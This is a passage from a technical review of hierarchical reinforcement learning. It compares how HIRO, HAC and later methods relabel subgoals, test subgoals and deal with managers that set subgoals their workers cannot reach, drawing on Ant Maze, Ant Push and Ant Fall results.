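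Wang and colleagues compared several relabeling methods on a version of Ant Maze. HIRO's method led to faster learning than HAC's, and both were faster than no relabeling. GCMR's method was slightly better than HIRO's, but only with soft relabeling, and the result was sensitive to the size of the shift. Without soft relabeling, GCMR did worse than HIRO early in training. They concluded that their model-based correction "did not yield significant effects", and suggested that accumulating prediction errors might be the reason.

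Better predictions might not have helped much. In the one-dimensional example, a perfect model would change the best label from 2.25 to 2.2. That subgoal would take the current worker to 1.65, which is slightly further from the recorded 1.75 than the 1.69 it reaches with HIRO's label. The score measures how well the actions match, and a closer match doesn't always bring the worker closer to the recorded position.

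*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Optimal Level Synchronization* (Kim, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search over ten candidates with a direct calculation. It adds an invertible network to the worker, which can run backwards from an output to the input that produced it. Given a recorded output, this network can calculate a subgoal that fits the worker's current parameters. A separate network chooses the torques, and the method trains the two networks together so that they stay consistent.

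Kim and colleagues tested this method on two versions each of Ant Push and Ant Fall, building on HIRO's released code. With HIRO's default subgoals, their method started more slowly on one version of Ant Push but was considerably better by the end of training. On one version of Ant Fall, it learned much faster at first but ended slightly below HIRO. The differences on the other two versions were small. Kim and colleagues had tuned the network sizes for their own method and used the same sizes for HIRO, which could have put HIRO at a disadvantage.

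An exact inverse also can't resolve the conflict when steps in the same segment need different subgoals. In the example, the two recorded moves require subgoals of 2 and 2.5, so no single subgoal fits both.

### The subgoal that the manager stops learning about

*Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) raises a different objection, which would apply even if every new label were perfect. When HIRO changes the label from 4 to 2.25, the manager learns about the value of subgoal 2.25. It gets no direct evidence about subgoal 4, although it chose 4 and might choose it again. Its estimate for 4 may still change, but only as a side effect of using one network to estimate the values of all subgoals.

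This could happen often. In 16 trained agents that used relabeling, Liu and Jing found that only 27.9% of the relabeled inputs kept their recorded subgoal. The proportion in HIRO might differ, because these agents used Liu and Jing's own method, which also relabels the later parts of each segment separately.

Their method, HTB, evaluates a subgoal one step at a time. An action has the same physical effect whatever the subgoal is, so a single recorded step can help to evaluate any subgoal. HTB estimates how much task reward will follow when the worker takes a given action with a given subgoal and number of steps left. To evaluate a subgoal, it looks up this estimate for the action the current worker would take. The calculation continues with the same subgoal if steps remain after that action and with the manager's next choice if not, so HTB must keep track of the remaining steps.

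This lets the manager keep learning about a subgoal of 4, but it doesn't provide missing experience. Given that subgoal, the current worker would move 2 units, but the recorded move was 1 unit. Unless another record contains a longer move from a similar position, the network has to extrapolate what a move of 2 would lead to. The method's theoretical guarantee also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant about the environment, but in Liu and Jing's versions of Ant Push and Ant Fall, the agent doesn't observe the block.

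HTB combines the one-step estimates with longer ones, which add up the recorded rewards until the end of the segment and still use HIRO's kind of relabeling. In the main experiments, the longer estimates had 95% of the weight.

After 10 million steps, HTB succeeded in 32.8% of test episodes on Ant Fall, compared with 9.6% for Liu and Jing's implementation of HIRO. On Ant Push, the figures were 14.0% and 0.0%. These numbers for HIRO are far below those from 2018, and the experiments differed in several ways:

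| | 2018 experiments | 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Original HIRO code | New version in PyTorch |
| Training runs per task | 10 | 5 |
| Policy used for the score | Best found within 10 million steps | The one at exactly 10 million steps |
| Worker's discount factor | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| HIRO's success on Ant Fall | 66% | 9.6% |
| HIRO's success on Ant Push | 92% | 0.0% |

Much else was the same, including the number of candidate subgoals, the buffer sizes and the learning rates of the actors and critics. Both teams tested policies every 50,000 steps, which gives 200 tests per run. In 2018, a run could get full credit for a policy that worked at 6 million steps but had stopped working by the end, whereas in 2026 it would get none. This could account for a lot of the gap, since performance on these tasks can be unstable. Watanabe and colleagues saw success rates on Ant Push and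 Ant Fall fluctuate during training, though they used a modified version of HIRO.

The worker's discount factor may have contributed too. At 0.95, the current ten-step segment accounts for about 40% of the total weight in the worker's value estimate, compared with 9.6% at 0.99. The worker in the 2026 experiments therefore had less incentive to take a detour that increases its reward only after the segment ends. Neither team tested how much this mattered, and Liu and Jing state that they did not aim to reproduce the original software exactly.

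The new implementation of HIRO worked at least partly, since its ants clearly got closer to the target on Ant Push. Their reward averaged −11.1 per step, while an ant that stayed at the start would get −19. They may have got closer by pushing the block straight ahead until it jammed.

Watanabe and colleagues' PyTorch version of HIRO started to succeed on Ant Maze, Ant Push and Ant Fall, although two to four times later than their modified version. Liu and Jing's figures are therefore a poor guide to what HIRO can achieve. They are more useful for comparing HIRO with HTB, which ran under the same conditions.

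On Ant Fall, HTB's advantage was 23.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.8 to 39.2. On Ant Push, the interval was 0 to 32.4, so with five runs the advantage could be due to chance.

HTB differs from HIRO in several ways, but another experiment helps to isolate the effect of learning about the original subgoal. When Liu and Jing removed only the one-step estimates, success on Ant Fall dropped by 19.2 points, to 13.6%. Most of the gain over HIRO on this task therefore came from the part of HTB that addresses their objection. On Ant Push, success dropped by only 0.8 points, so the objection seems to matter more on some tasks than on others.

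### When relabeling helps

Liu and Jing also ran HTB without relabeling. Success fell from 32.8% to 24.4% on Ant Fall and from 14.0% to 0.8% on Ant Push. This agrees with the 2018 finding that the correction is useful on these two tasks, although relabeling helped at some weights on the longer estimates and hurt at others.

On Reacher, a simpler goal-reaching task, 60 of 64 combinations of settings had higher average success without relabeling. In one version of the task, turning relabeling off raised HTB's success from 32% to 96%.

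That last result is better evidence about the combination of methods than about relabeling alone. When only the longer estimates were used, the success rate on the same task was about 93% with relabeling and 95% without. The problem arose when HTB trained one network on both relabeled and original subgoals. Liu and Jing found that the two kinds of training pulled the network in less similar directions when relabeling was on.

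Relabeling is therefore worth testing on each task. The evidence for it is strongest on tasks where the manager has to coordinate movements around a block. On simpler tasks, outdated labels may do less damage than inaccurate new ones.

### What the correction leaves alone

HIRO's correction changes the manager's data but not the worker's reward. The worker has its own buffer, which keeps the subgoals the manager actually set and the rewards for approaching them. HIRO uses the worker's policy to score candidate subgoals, but this doesn't train the worker. HTB's new estimates also train only the manager. A worker bounded in reward therefore stays that way after the correction, which doesn't make it look further ahead.

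The correction influences which subgoals the worker receives later. HIRO looks for a subgoal that would make the current worker repeat the earlier behaviour, and it keeps the task reward that the behaviour earned. It doesn't check whether the worker achieved the manager's original subgoal.

Suppose a worker accidentally knocks a block aside on its way to a subgoal, opening a shortcut to the target. Relabeling pairs the worker's movements with a subgoal that would produce them now, and the recorded reward raises the manager's estimate of that subgoal's value. The manager can then learn to set that subgoal to get the block moved.

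## Hindsight and subgoal testing in Hierarchical Actor-Critic

HIRO's manager learns what happens when the current worker pursues each subgoal, whereas the manager in Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) mostly learns what would happen if the worker were perfect. This target stays the same throughout training because a perfect worker has nothing left to learn. The actual worker is still imperfect during training, so HAC edits the worker's records to look as if a perfect one had produced them.

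### Levels inside levels

Every level of HAC except the lowest acts by setting a subgoal for the level below. When three levels control an ant, the top level observes the state and the task goal, then chooses a state for the middle level to reach. The middle level chooses a closer state for the bottom level, which chooses the torques.

Each level has at most *H* attempts to reach its goal. An attempt is one action at the bottom level and one complete subgoal at the levels above. A level returns control when it reaches its goal, when it runs out of attempts, or when the agent reaches a goal that a higher level is pursuing.

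Because the attempts multiply across levels, a three-level agent in Levy and colleagues' experiments can take up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 actions with *H* at 10, although no level has to learn a sequence of more than ten decisions.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and Saenko, 2018), an earlier paper on the method, uses a row of five squares to explain why shorter sequences help. The agent starts on square 1, must reach square 5, and for simplicity always moves right. An agent with one level learns backwards from the goal. It learns to move right from square 4 in the first episode, from square 3 in the second, and so on, so it needs four episodes. With two levels and two moves per subgoal, the manager learns in the first episode that it can set square 5 as the subgoal from square 3. In the second, it learns that it can set square 3 as the subgoal from square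 1. The worker learns both two-step walks during the same two episodes.

In an experiment on a row of nine squares, three-level agents approached a 100% success rate after 3 episodes, while single-level agents took 8.

This speed depends on the levels learning at the same time, which causes non-stationarity between them. Exploration adds to the problem because, during normal training in HAC, 20% of a level's choices are completely random and the rest include Gaussian noise. So even if a worker's policy stopped changing, the same subgoal could lead to a different place each time.

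### Three kinds of record

Levy and colleagues illustrate HAC's training data with a two-level robot that has to reach a yellow flag, with *H* at 5. The robot starts at s₀ and is at s₁ after the first segment, s₂ after the second and so on up to s₅, without reaching the flag. HAC adds three kinds of record to the levels' replay buffers:

| Record | Level that learns from it | Start | Action | Reward | End | Goal | Discount factor |
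|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight action | Manager | s₀ | s₁ (in place of g₀) | −1 | s₁ | Flag | γ |
| Hindsight goal | Worker | One step before s₁ | Joint torques | 0 | s₁ | s₁ (in place of g₀) | 0 |
| Hindsight goal | Manager | s₄ | s₅ | 0 | s₅ | s₅ (in place of the flag) | 0 |
| Subgoal test | Manager | s₂ | g₂ | −5 | s₃ | Flag | 0 |

In the first segment, the manager sets the subgoal g₀, but the worker only reaches s₁ after five actions. HAC records that the manager set s₁ as the subgoal and the robot reached it, because a record of g₀ leading to s₁ may stop being true as the worker improves. The robot has just gone from s₀ to s₁ in five actions, so a perfect worker could do the same when given s₁ as its subgoal, and the edited record stays correct however the worker changes.

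The manager learns from these hindsight actions which chain of states leads towards the flag. The states are a suitable distance apart because the worker covered each gap in at most five actions.

This reasoning assumes that a good worker could reach s₁ again on purpose, which may be false if the environment is random. Suppose a gate on the robot's route is open one time in ten. When the gate is open, HAC records that the subgoal "far side" leads to the far side. When it is closed, HAC replaces the subgoal with the near side, where the robot stopped. None of these records shows the gate stopping the robot. Only a subgoal test can reveal those failures, so without one the manager would learn that it can always reach the far side.

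Randomness also makes it inefficient to keep the same subgoal for all *H* attempts, because a better one may appear partway through. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) let the higher level choose a new subgoal at every step after training. In a grid world they solved exactly, this cut the expected number of steps from 12 to 11, and retraining the higher level for the new arrangement cut it to 8. Choosing at every step also improved results in their experiments with HAC. They proved that the change can't hurt a two-level system if the higher level's policy is optimal for the original arrangement, but that it can hurt systems with more levels.

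The robot never reached the flag, so all of its hindsight action records have a reward of −1, and the manager can't learn from them which states are close to success. HAC therefore adds hindsight goals at every level, using the technique from the bit-flipping example. For the worker, it copies a segment and replaces the subgoal with a state the robot reached, such as s₁, so that the fifth action counts as a success.

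For the manager, HAC copies the hindsight action records and changes the goal from the flag to a state such as s₅. In the last copy, s₅ has replaced both the original subgoal and the flag, so the record shows a manager that had the task of reaching s₅, set s₅ as the subgoal, and succeeded.

Hindsight goals don't help every system. When Nachum and colleagues relabeled the HIRO worker's experience with randomly sampled subgoals, the system learned faster at first, but its performance soon levelled off. They suggested that the worker's task had become harder because it had to learn to reach almost any possible subgoal, not just the ones the manager sets. HAC avoids some of this difficulty by relabeling with a state that the agent reached in the same segment.

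### Testing whether a subgoal is realistic

Hindsight actions cover only subgoals that the agent reached within *H* attempts. The flag is more than five actions away from s₂, so the manager never gets a hindsight action record that starts at s₂ and has the flag as its subgoal. The manager's critic is a neural network, so it still outputs a value for that subgoal. If the value is high, the manager will keep setting the flag as a subgoal, and no hindsight record will correct that value.

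HAC therefore tests about 30% of subgoals. During a test, all the levels below follow their current policies without exploration noise. If they miss the subgoal, the manager receives a record with the original subgoal and a reward of −*H*. In the example, the robot misses g₂ and ends up at s₃, so the manager's reward is −5.

The discount factor in this record is 0, so the critic's target is only the penalty. If the target also included the value of s₃, it would depend on where the current worker stopped, and the non-stationarity would return. The failed test also produces an ordinary hindsight action record, with s₃ as the subgoal.

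HierQ, the version of HAC for grid worlds, doesn't use subgoal tests. It stores its values in a table and sets them all low at the start, so a subgoal that the worker has never reached keeps its low value. This wouldn't be reliable with a neural network, where training on one subgoal also changes the values of others.

With tests, what the manager learns about a subgoal depends on who could reach it:

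- If even a perfect worker would need more than *H* attempts, the manager receives only penalties for that subgoal, and its estimated value falls to −*H*.
- If the current worker can already reach it, tests have little effect, and the hindsight records determine its value.
- If a perfect worker could reach it but the current one can't, the manager receives both penalties and hindsight records, and the estimate is a weighted average of the two.

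For example, suppose *H* is 5, the hindsight records alone would give an ambitious subgoal a value of −2, and a safer subgoal that the worker can already reach has a value of −3. If one in five of the records for the ambitious subgoal is a penalty, its average is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−5) = −2.6, and the manager still chooses it. If four in five are penalties, the average is −4.4, and the manager chooses the safer subgoal until the worker improves.

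Levy and colleagues expect the average to be close to the hindsight value, because every segment produces a hindsight action record and only some produce a penalty. This is true of the buffer as a whole but may not be true of a particular subgoal. When the worker misses a subgoal, the hindsight record describes the state the worker reached instead, so a subgoal that it nearly always misses could have far more penalties than hindsight records. For such subgoals, HAC's manager learns mainly about the current worker, much as HIRO's does.

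Levy and colleagues acknowledged in their 2018 paper that the manager can receive conflicting information about the same subgoal. They expected the conflicts to average out in the short term and to fade as the worker's policy settled.

The noise has to be off during a test because it can make the worker miss a subgoal that its policy would otherwise reach. If 20% of actions are completely random, only about 11% of ten-action segments contain no random action (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107). Levy and colleagues tried penalising every missed subgoal, including those the lower levels missed with the noise on, and three-level agents did significantly worse.

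They think this probably led the managers to set subgoals too close. Noise is less likely to keep the agent from reaching a nearby subgoal than a distant one, so a manager can avoid penalties by setting nearby subgoals. It then needs a longer sequence of subgoals to reach its own goal, which takes longer to learn. Removing the tests altogether also hurt performance.

Only the level that set the missed subgoal receives the penalty. The bottom worker's reward still depends only on its subgoal and the state it reaches, so the worker remains bounded in reward. The middle level of a three-level agent doesn't quite fit that definition, because its reward can also depend on whether the level below reached the subgoal that the middle level set. Like the bottom worker, though, it receives no separate reward for the overall task.

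### Why the worker's route can't affect the manager's reward

Hindsight actions work only if the manager's reward depends on where the worker ends up, not on its route. HAC treats each segment as if a perfect worker had produced it, but the route a perfect worker would have taken is unknown. HAC's managers receive −1 for each subgoal that doesn't bring the agent to the goal and 0 for one that does, so every route between the same two states earns the same reward.

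Liu and Jing's paper on HTB gives an example of the problem with other rewards. Two workers reach the same subgoal, but one collects a total reward of 1 on the way and the other collects 10. This could happen in a room with coins on the floor, if an early worker walks straight across and picks up one coin while a later worker takes a curved path and picks up ten. Because both reach the subgoal, HAC has nothing to relabel, and the manager's buffer contains records with the same start, subgoal and end but different rewards. If there are equally many of each, the manager's estimate of the reward is 5.5, which is wrong for both workers.

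HIRO's relabeling is at least aimed at this problem, because it tries to keep the reward of 1 with the behaviour that earned it.

In HAC, a perfect worker reaches its subgoal in as few steps as possible. If the straight path is the quickest, a perfect worker takes it and collects one coin, so waiting for the worker to become perfect wouldn't give the manager the larger reward. To get the other nine coins, the manager would have to set a series of subgoals along the curved path.

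The penalty for a failed test is also sized for rewards of −1 and 0. In Ant Push, the task reward at the start is −19 per step, or −190 for a ten-step segment. If a designer used this reward in HAC with *H* at 10, the manager would receive only −10 for failing a test, and no later rewards would count because the discount factor is 0. Impossible subgoals would look like the best available, so the designer would need a much larger penalty.

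The restriction also matters for the worker's side effects. In HIRO, a designer could add a penalty for breaking a vase to the task reward, and the manager could learn to set subgoals that lead the worker around the vase. A manager in HAC can't have a penalty for what happens along the way, although its goal could specify that the vase is intact at the end. The designer could put the penalty in the bottom level's reward, since Levy and colleagues leave that choice open, but then the worker would no longer be bounded in reward.

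### Results with one, two and three levels

Levy and colleagues tested agents with one, two and three levels on grid worlds and four simulated control tasks. In the control tasks, the agents had to balance an inverted pendulum, move a robot arm to a goal, walk an ant to a goal, and walk an ant through four rooms. The results are averages over 50 training runs for each grid world and at least 7 for each control task.

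Three-level agents did better than two-level agents on every task, and two-level agents did better than single-level ones. The single-level agents also used hindsight goals, so the hierarchy must have contributed something beyond hindsight replay. According to Levy and colleagues, HAC was the first method to learn three levels in parallel on tasks with continuous states and actions.

The agents also differed in *H*, the number of attempts allowed per subgoal. On the control tasks, two-level agents usually had 20 to 30 attempts, while three-level agents had 10. The two-level agents could therefore take 400 to 900 actions, compared with 1,000 for the three-level agents, but each of their levels had to learn sequences two or three times as long. The comparison fits the explanation that short sequences are easier to learn, but it doesn't show that adding a level would help if *H* stayed the same.

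In the 2018 experiments, Levy and colleagues found that three levels did better than two on six of seven tasks, so an extra level may not always be worthwhile. Those experiments included a pick-and-place task that isn't in the final paper.

### HAC against HIRO

Levy and colleagues also compared two-level HAC with HIRO on the pendulum, robot arm and ant goal-reaching tasks. HAC did significantly better on all three. They point out that HIRO's manager learns about the current worker, so it may not learn anything useful until the worker stabilizes, whereas HAC's manager can start learning straight away.

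*HAC Explore* (2021), a paper on a later extension of HAC, offers a similar explanation. HIRO doesn't always replace the original subgoal with the state the worker reached, which may make it less effective against non-stationarity. (That state is one of HIRO's ten candidates, so HIRO does sometimes choose it.)

But HIRO also differs from HAC in that it doesn't use hindsight goals at either level. This could explain much of the result, since HAC's experiments used sparse rewards, which give the agent no feedback until it succeeds. HIRO's own navigation tasks reward the manager at every step for getting closer to the target. In *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021), HIRO learned very quickly in a maze with this kind of dense reward, but did much worse on two harder tasks with sparse rewards. HIRO's worker gets feedback on its subgoals with either kind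 of reward, so only the manager is short of feedback when rewards are sparse, and HAC's hindsight goals would help there.

Later comparisons have favoured HIRO, but they often tested only parts of HAC. In their 2019 experiments, for example, Nachum and colleagues built their version of HAC by adding hindsight goals for the worker to HIRO. Without hindsight actions or subgoal tests, it says little about HAC's way of training a manager. Two other comparisons are more informative, though both also differ from the original:

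| | Levy and colleagues' three tasks | Ant Maze (Wang and colleagues) | Bipedal Soccer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Sparse | Sparse | At every step, based on distance |
| Do subgoals cover everything the task reward depends on? | Yes | Yes | No, they leave out the ball |
| What the experiment used from HAC | The full algorithm | The relabeling rule | Hindsight and subgoal tests, with a different worker reward |
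| What did better | HAC | HIRO's relabeling rule | HIRO |

In the Ant Maze comparison, Wang and colleagues found that HIRO's relabeling led to faster learning than HAC's. The task reward was sparse, so a dense reward can't explain HIRO's advantage here. The result also counts against the explanation in *HAC Explore*, because HAC's rule of always using the state reached did worse.

HAC's labels are correct only for a worker that reaches its subgoals exactly. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the past worker would have stopped at 0.77 and the current one would stop at 1.31, so HAC's label of 1.75 fits the past worker even worse than the current one. Wang and colleagues' argument that the labels suit the past worker and not the current one is therefore not quite right.

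HAC's labels should therefore become more accurate as the worker gets better at reaching its subgoals. If it never gets very good, the labels stay wrong, and the manager can learn this only from subgoal tests. This may be the important difference in Ant Maze, where the worker has a fixed number of steps and can earn reward without reaching the subgoal. In HAC's own experiments, the designers chose how close the worker had to get to the subgoal, and the segment continued until it got there or ran out of attempts.

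*Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues, 2019) tested both systems on Bipedal Soccer, in which a two-legged robot has to walk to a ball and dribble it to a target. HAC couldn't solve the task, and HIRO solved it but needed twice as many steps as the paper's method, CHER, which trains the manager partly on the worker's expected reward.

Bipedal Soccer breaks both assumptions behind hindsight actions. The robot earns reward at every step, so a segment's total reward depends on the route. The subgoals also describe only the robot's body, so two workers could finish in the same pose even if one kicked the ball towards the target and the other missed it. HAC would give both segments the same label, although they leave the manager in very different situations. HIRO's relabeling uses the recorded actions, which include the kick.

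The failure may have other causes, because Kreidieh and colleagues changed HAC to make it more comparable with the other systems. They switched its learning algorithm to TD3, replaced the worker's reward for reaching a subgoal with HIRO's reward for being close to it, and expressed subgoals as changes from the robot's current state. They didn't test which of these changes, if any, made a difference.

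The results on Ant Gather show more clearly what HAC's methods contribute when the route matters. The ant collects apples and bombs on its way, so two routes to the same place can earn different rewards. Adding CHER's change to HAC improved its performance, but the combination still did worse than CHER alone, so the manager learned better on this task without HAC's hindsight and subgoal tests.

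## Managers that command subgoals the worker cannot reach

HIRO's manager receives the task reward, and HAC's manager receives more reward when it needs fewer subgoals. Apart from HAC's penalty for failed subgoal tests, neither method penalizes the manager for setting a subgoal that the worker can't reach. Either manager can therefore choose such a subgoal if it leads to a higher return, or if the critic wrongly estimates that it will.

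"Exploitation" here means that the manager gains by setting subgoals that lie outside the worker's training, or whose literal attainment isn't what the manager needs. The word doesn't imply any intention. It covers three quite different situations:

- The manager's critic overestimates the value of an unrealistic subgoal. The gain exists only in the estimate, and the system as a whole does worse.
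- The subgoal is out of reach, but the worker's attempt moves the agent in a useful direction. The subgoal serves as a steering signal.
- The worker reaches every subgoal, but the sequence brings about something that none of the subgoals mentions, such as moving a block.

### HAC without subgoal tests

HAC tests subgoals to keep managers from overestimating the value of those the level below can't reach. To see how much the tests mattered, Levy and colleagues trained three-level agents without them. The managers always learned to set subgoals that the level below couldn't reach within *H* actions, and the estimated values of those subgoals were high. Some levels then had to learn much longer action sequences than they had trained on, and the agents did significantly worse than agents trained with the full method.

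Levy and colleagues think the values were high because no record showed that they should be low. Training pushes the actor towards whichever subgoal the critic rates highest, so a single overestimate can lead the manager to choose that subgoal, even if most of the critic's estimates are too low.

Hindsight may make one overestimate likely. As in the flag example, all the manager's successful records have the same state as both the subgoal and the goal. A network could learn from them that the best subgoal is always the goal itself, which is correct only when the goal is within *H* actions. The manager would then pass its own goal down to the next level. Levy and colleagues didn't test for this, but it would produce the pattern they saw.

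Subgoals the worker cannot reach make its job much longer. In a three-level agent with *H* at 10, the bottom level should need at most 10 actions for each subgoal. If both higher levels pass the task goal down unchanged, the bottom level may need up to 1,000. Each segment still ends after ten failed attempts, but the next segment starts with the same subgoal.

The worker is not trained to reach distant subgoals, because its hindsight goals are states from the same segment and so are never more than ten actions away. Its critic's estimates cannot go below −10, so when the subgoal is far away, no action scores higher than another. Levy and colleagues warn that an agent with such distant subgoals may act erratically.

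The worker's horizon is still bounded in the sense defined earlier, because its value estimates don't account for later subgoals. Its reward is also still bounded. But the horizon is short only when the manager sets nearby subgoals, and neither limit restricts the worker much if the current subgoal is the goal of the whole task.

### Distant subgoals as steering signals

An unreachable subgoal can also be useful to a manager whose estimates are accurate. HIRO's manager receives the task reward for what the ant does, so if the ant walks 1 unit forward whether the subgoal is 1 unit ahead or 10, both subgoals earn the same reward. With an imperfect worker, the distant subgoal may be better. The worker in the earlier one-dimensional example covers only part of the distance to its subgoal, so the manager has to set the subgoal past the point where the worker should stop.

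Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proved that near and distant subgoals can be equivalent. Suppose a segment lasts *k* steps, but an optimal worker would need more to reach its subgoal. The worker ends the segment at an intermediate state on a shortest path to that subgoal. If the manager sets that state as the subgoal instead, the worker takes the same *k* actions, because the first part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. (If several paths are equally short, the worker might take a different one but would still end in the same state.) The task reward therefore gives the manager no general reason to prefer the subgoal that the worker can reach.

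The proof assumes a deterministic environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It therefore doesn't cover subgoals the worker can never reach, such as a position inside an immovable wall. No path leads there, so there is no intermediate state to use instead. HIRO's worker would still walk up to the wall to reduce its distance to the subgoal, and the manager could set the impossible subgoal to bring the worker to the wall.

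HIRO's settings leave the manager plenty of room to steer the worker with subgoals it cannot reach. The manager can request a move of up to 10 units along each horizontal axis in a one-second segment. Nachum and colleagues don't report how far the ant can walk in that time, but the corridor in Ant Maze is about 48 units long and an episode has 50 segments. An ant that covered 10 units per segment would reach the end in 5 segments, but about 1 unit per segment is enough to arrive on time. If trained ants move at anything like the slower speed, most of the permitted range is out of reach.

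Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024) provide some direct evidence of steering in *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*. They plotted the ant's path alongside its subgoals on Ant Maze and Ant Push, and concluded that HIRO's manager has to set distant subgoals to guide the worker and that this makes exploration less efficient.

*State-Conditioned Adversarial Subgoal Generation* (2022) measured the distance between the agent and its subgoal at the end of each segment, averaged over ten training runs. The distance was larger for HIRO than for SAGA, the paper's own method. But a large distance alone doesn't show that the manager was steering the worker, since a manager that overestimates the value of unreachable subgoals would also produce one.

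Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, give more suggestive evidence from a different manager. They plotted subgoals and paths from 50 test episodes of Ant Push. The subgoals were scattered and criss-crossed around the block, yet the ants followed much the same smooth arc to the left of it. The ants can't have been visiting the subgoals one after another, so the subgoals worked more as directions to move in than as places to reach. Srivastava and Jerath attribute the scatter to the manager repeatedly changing its plan near the block, where a small push in the wrong direction can make the task impossible.

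A manager's steering can make the worker fall if the worker has trouble staying upright. When Luo and colleagues trained HIRO to guide a simulated humanoid through a maze, the robot fell over easily, which they attributed to the manager's poor guidance.

### Keeping subgoals close

One way to test whether a manager needs distant subgoals is to stop it from setting them. Zhang and colleagues' system, HRAC, penalises the manager for any subgoal that would take more than *k* steps to reach. The penalty is

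η × max(d/k − 1, 0)

where *d* is the smallest number of steps in which any policy could be expected to get there, and η sets the strength. With *k* at 10, a subgoal 8 steps away costs nothing, and one 25 steps away costs 1.5η.

Counting steps takes walls into account. *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning*, the longer version of the same work, points out that HIRO's limit of 10 units only roughly controls the straight-line distance. A point 8 units away on the other side of a wall is within the limit even if the ant would have to walk 40 units to reach it.

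The true value of *d* is hard to calculate, so HRAC estimates only whether it is above or below *k*. For the ant, it divides the floor into 1-by-1 cells and keeps a table of which pairs of cells the ant has travelled between in *k* steps or fewer. A neural network uses this table to learn a map that places cells close together if they are within *k* steps of each other and further apart if they aren't. The manager's training includes a penalty based on distance in this map.

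Zhang and colleagues compared HRAC with HIRO on five tasks, with five training runs each. HRAC learned faster and performed better on four of them, including Ant Gather and two versions of Ant Maze, and did about as well as HIRO on the fifth, a grid maze. So HIRO's managers gained no overall advantage from distant subgoals on these tasks.

They also tried subtracting 1 from the manager's reward for each subgoal that was too far away, but this worked less well. They think the map gives stronger guidance because it has a slope that the manager can follow towards closer subgoals, whereas the penalty is the same however far away the subgoal is.

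HRAC's main drawback is the size of its table. A 24-by-24 room has 576 cells, so the table has 331,776 entries, one for each pair of cells, which is manageable. But Zhang and colleagues' subgoals specify only horizontal position, while HIRO's original subgoals for the ant consist of 15 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into ten would create 10¹⁵ cells. HRAC also needs 50,000 steps of random movement before the main training starts.

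The map can also be wrong. If a block closes a passage, the table still lists the cells on either side as neighbours. The basic version of the network also gives the same distance in both directions, even though an ant that can drop off a ledge may be unable to climb back. Zhang and colleagues suggest using two networks when movements aren't reversible.

These problems may matter in tasks with movable blocks. In Srivastava and Jerath's experiments, HRAC never succeeded on Ant Fall and averaged 18% on Ant Push, with a standard error of 18 points over five runs. Because success rates can't be negative, the standard error can equal the mean only if one run succeeded about 90% of the time and the other four always failed.

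### Scoring how the worker responds

Other remedies are based on how the worker responds to a subgoal, so they don't need a map of the environment. BrHPO, by Luo and colleagues, divides the worker's distance from the subgoal at the end of the segment by its distance at the start. Getting from 10 units away to 3 gives a ratio of 0.3, which counts as better than getting from 5 to 2, a ratio of 0.4. BrHPO adds λ₁ times this ratio to the manager's policy loss and subtracts λ₂ times the ratio from the worker's reward.

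In tests on Ant Maze and Ant Push, removing the manager's penalty hurt performance more than removing the worker's, so the choice of subgoals seems to matter more than the extra incentive to reach them. λ₁ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the manager sets subgoals without regard to what the worker can do, and if it is too large, the manager explores too little. The method also needs a worker reward based on distance, so it doesn't suit workers rewarded only for reaching the subgoal.

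A low ratio doesn't always mean that the subgoal was realistic. The later worker in the one-dimensional example covers three-quarters of any distance in a segment, so its ratio is 0.25 for every subgoal. BrHPO's penalty would give the manager no reason to choose a closer one.

BrHPO also fits the definition of "bounded in reward" only loosely, because the worker's reward for one step depends on the outcome of the whole segment. That reward still includes nothing about the overall task or later subgoals.

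Srivastava and Jerath's system, S3, favours subgoals with predictable outcomes. It trains an extra network to predict where the worker will be at the end of a segment, given the starting state and the subgoal. The network outputs a range of possible end states, and the manager's penalty is β times their total variance. If a subgoal in a narrow doorway sometimes leaves the worker on one side and sometimes on the other, it gets a larger penalty than a subgoal in an open hallway.

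On Ant Fall, S3 succeeded in 37.4% of test episodes after 5 million steps, compared with 5.9% for HIRO and 0% for HRAC. HIRO's standard error was also 5.9 points, so its successes again came from one run out of five. Because S3 is an addition to HRAC, its higher success rate suggests that predictability made the difference. Srivastava and Jerath point out that small differences in how the ant approaches the block can lead to very different outcomes in this task. On Ant Push and Ant Maze, the three systems' averages were too close to rank them.

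The form of the penalty limits how much it can reduce exploitation. The published pseudocode subtracts the variance of the segment the manager has just set from the manager's reward, and adds back the amount it subtracted for the previous segment. Over an episode, almost everything cancels except the last subtraction. Srivastava and Jerath chose this form so that the penalty wouldn't change which policy is best. Unreachable subgoals therefore remain the better choice if they earn more task reward, and the penalty mainly makes reliable subgoals easier to find during training.

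S3's other drawbacks are the additional network and a bias toward cautious subgoals. Learning also became unstable when Srivastava and Jerath used segments of 50 steps or more.

The last remedy, CHER, makes the manager share in the worker's results. Kreidieh and colleagues argue that a manager with only the task reward can't tell whether a segment went badly because the subgoal was a poor choice or because the worker couldn't carry it out. In CHER, the manager maximises

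η′ₘ = ηₘ + λη_w

where ηₘ is its expected return from the task, η_w is the worker's expected return for reaching the subgoal, and λ sets how much the worker's return counts. The manager can learn from the worker's critic how a small change to the subgoal would affect the worker's return.

On Ant Gather, CHER's best return averaged 4.10 over ten runs, compared with 3.04 for the same system with λ at 0. The results also varied less between runs, with a margin of 0.18 instead of 0.54. However, CHER learned more slowly at first. Increasing λ slowed training further, and too large a value could stop it without making the worker's own returns much better than at the best setting. The value that worked on Ant Gather was only 0.01.

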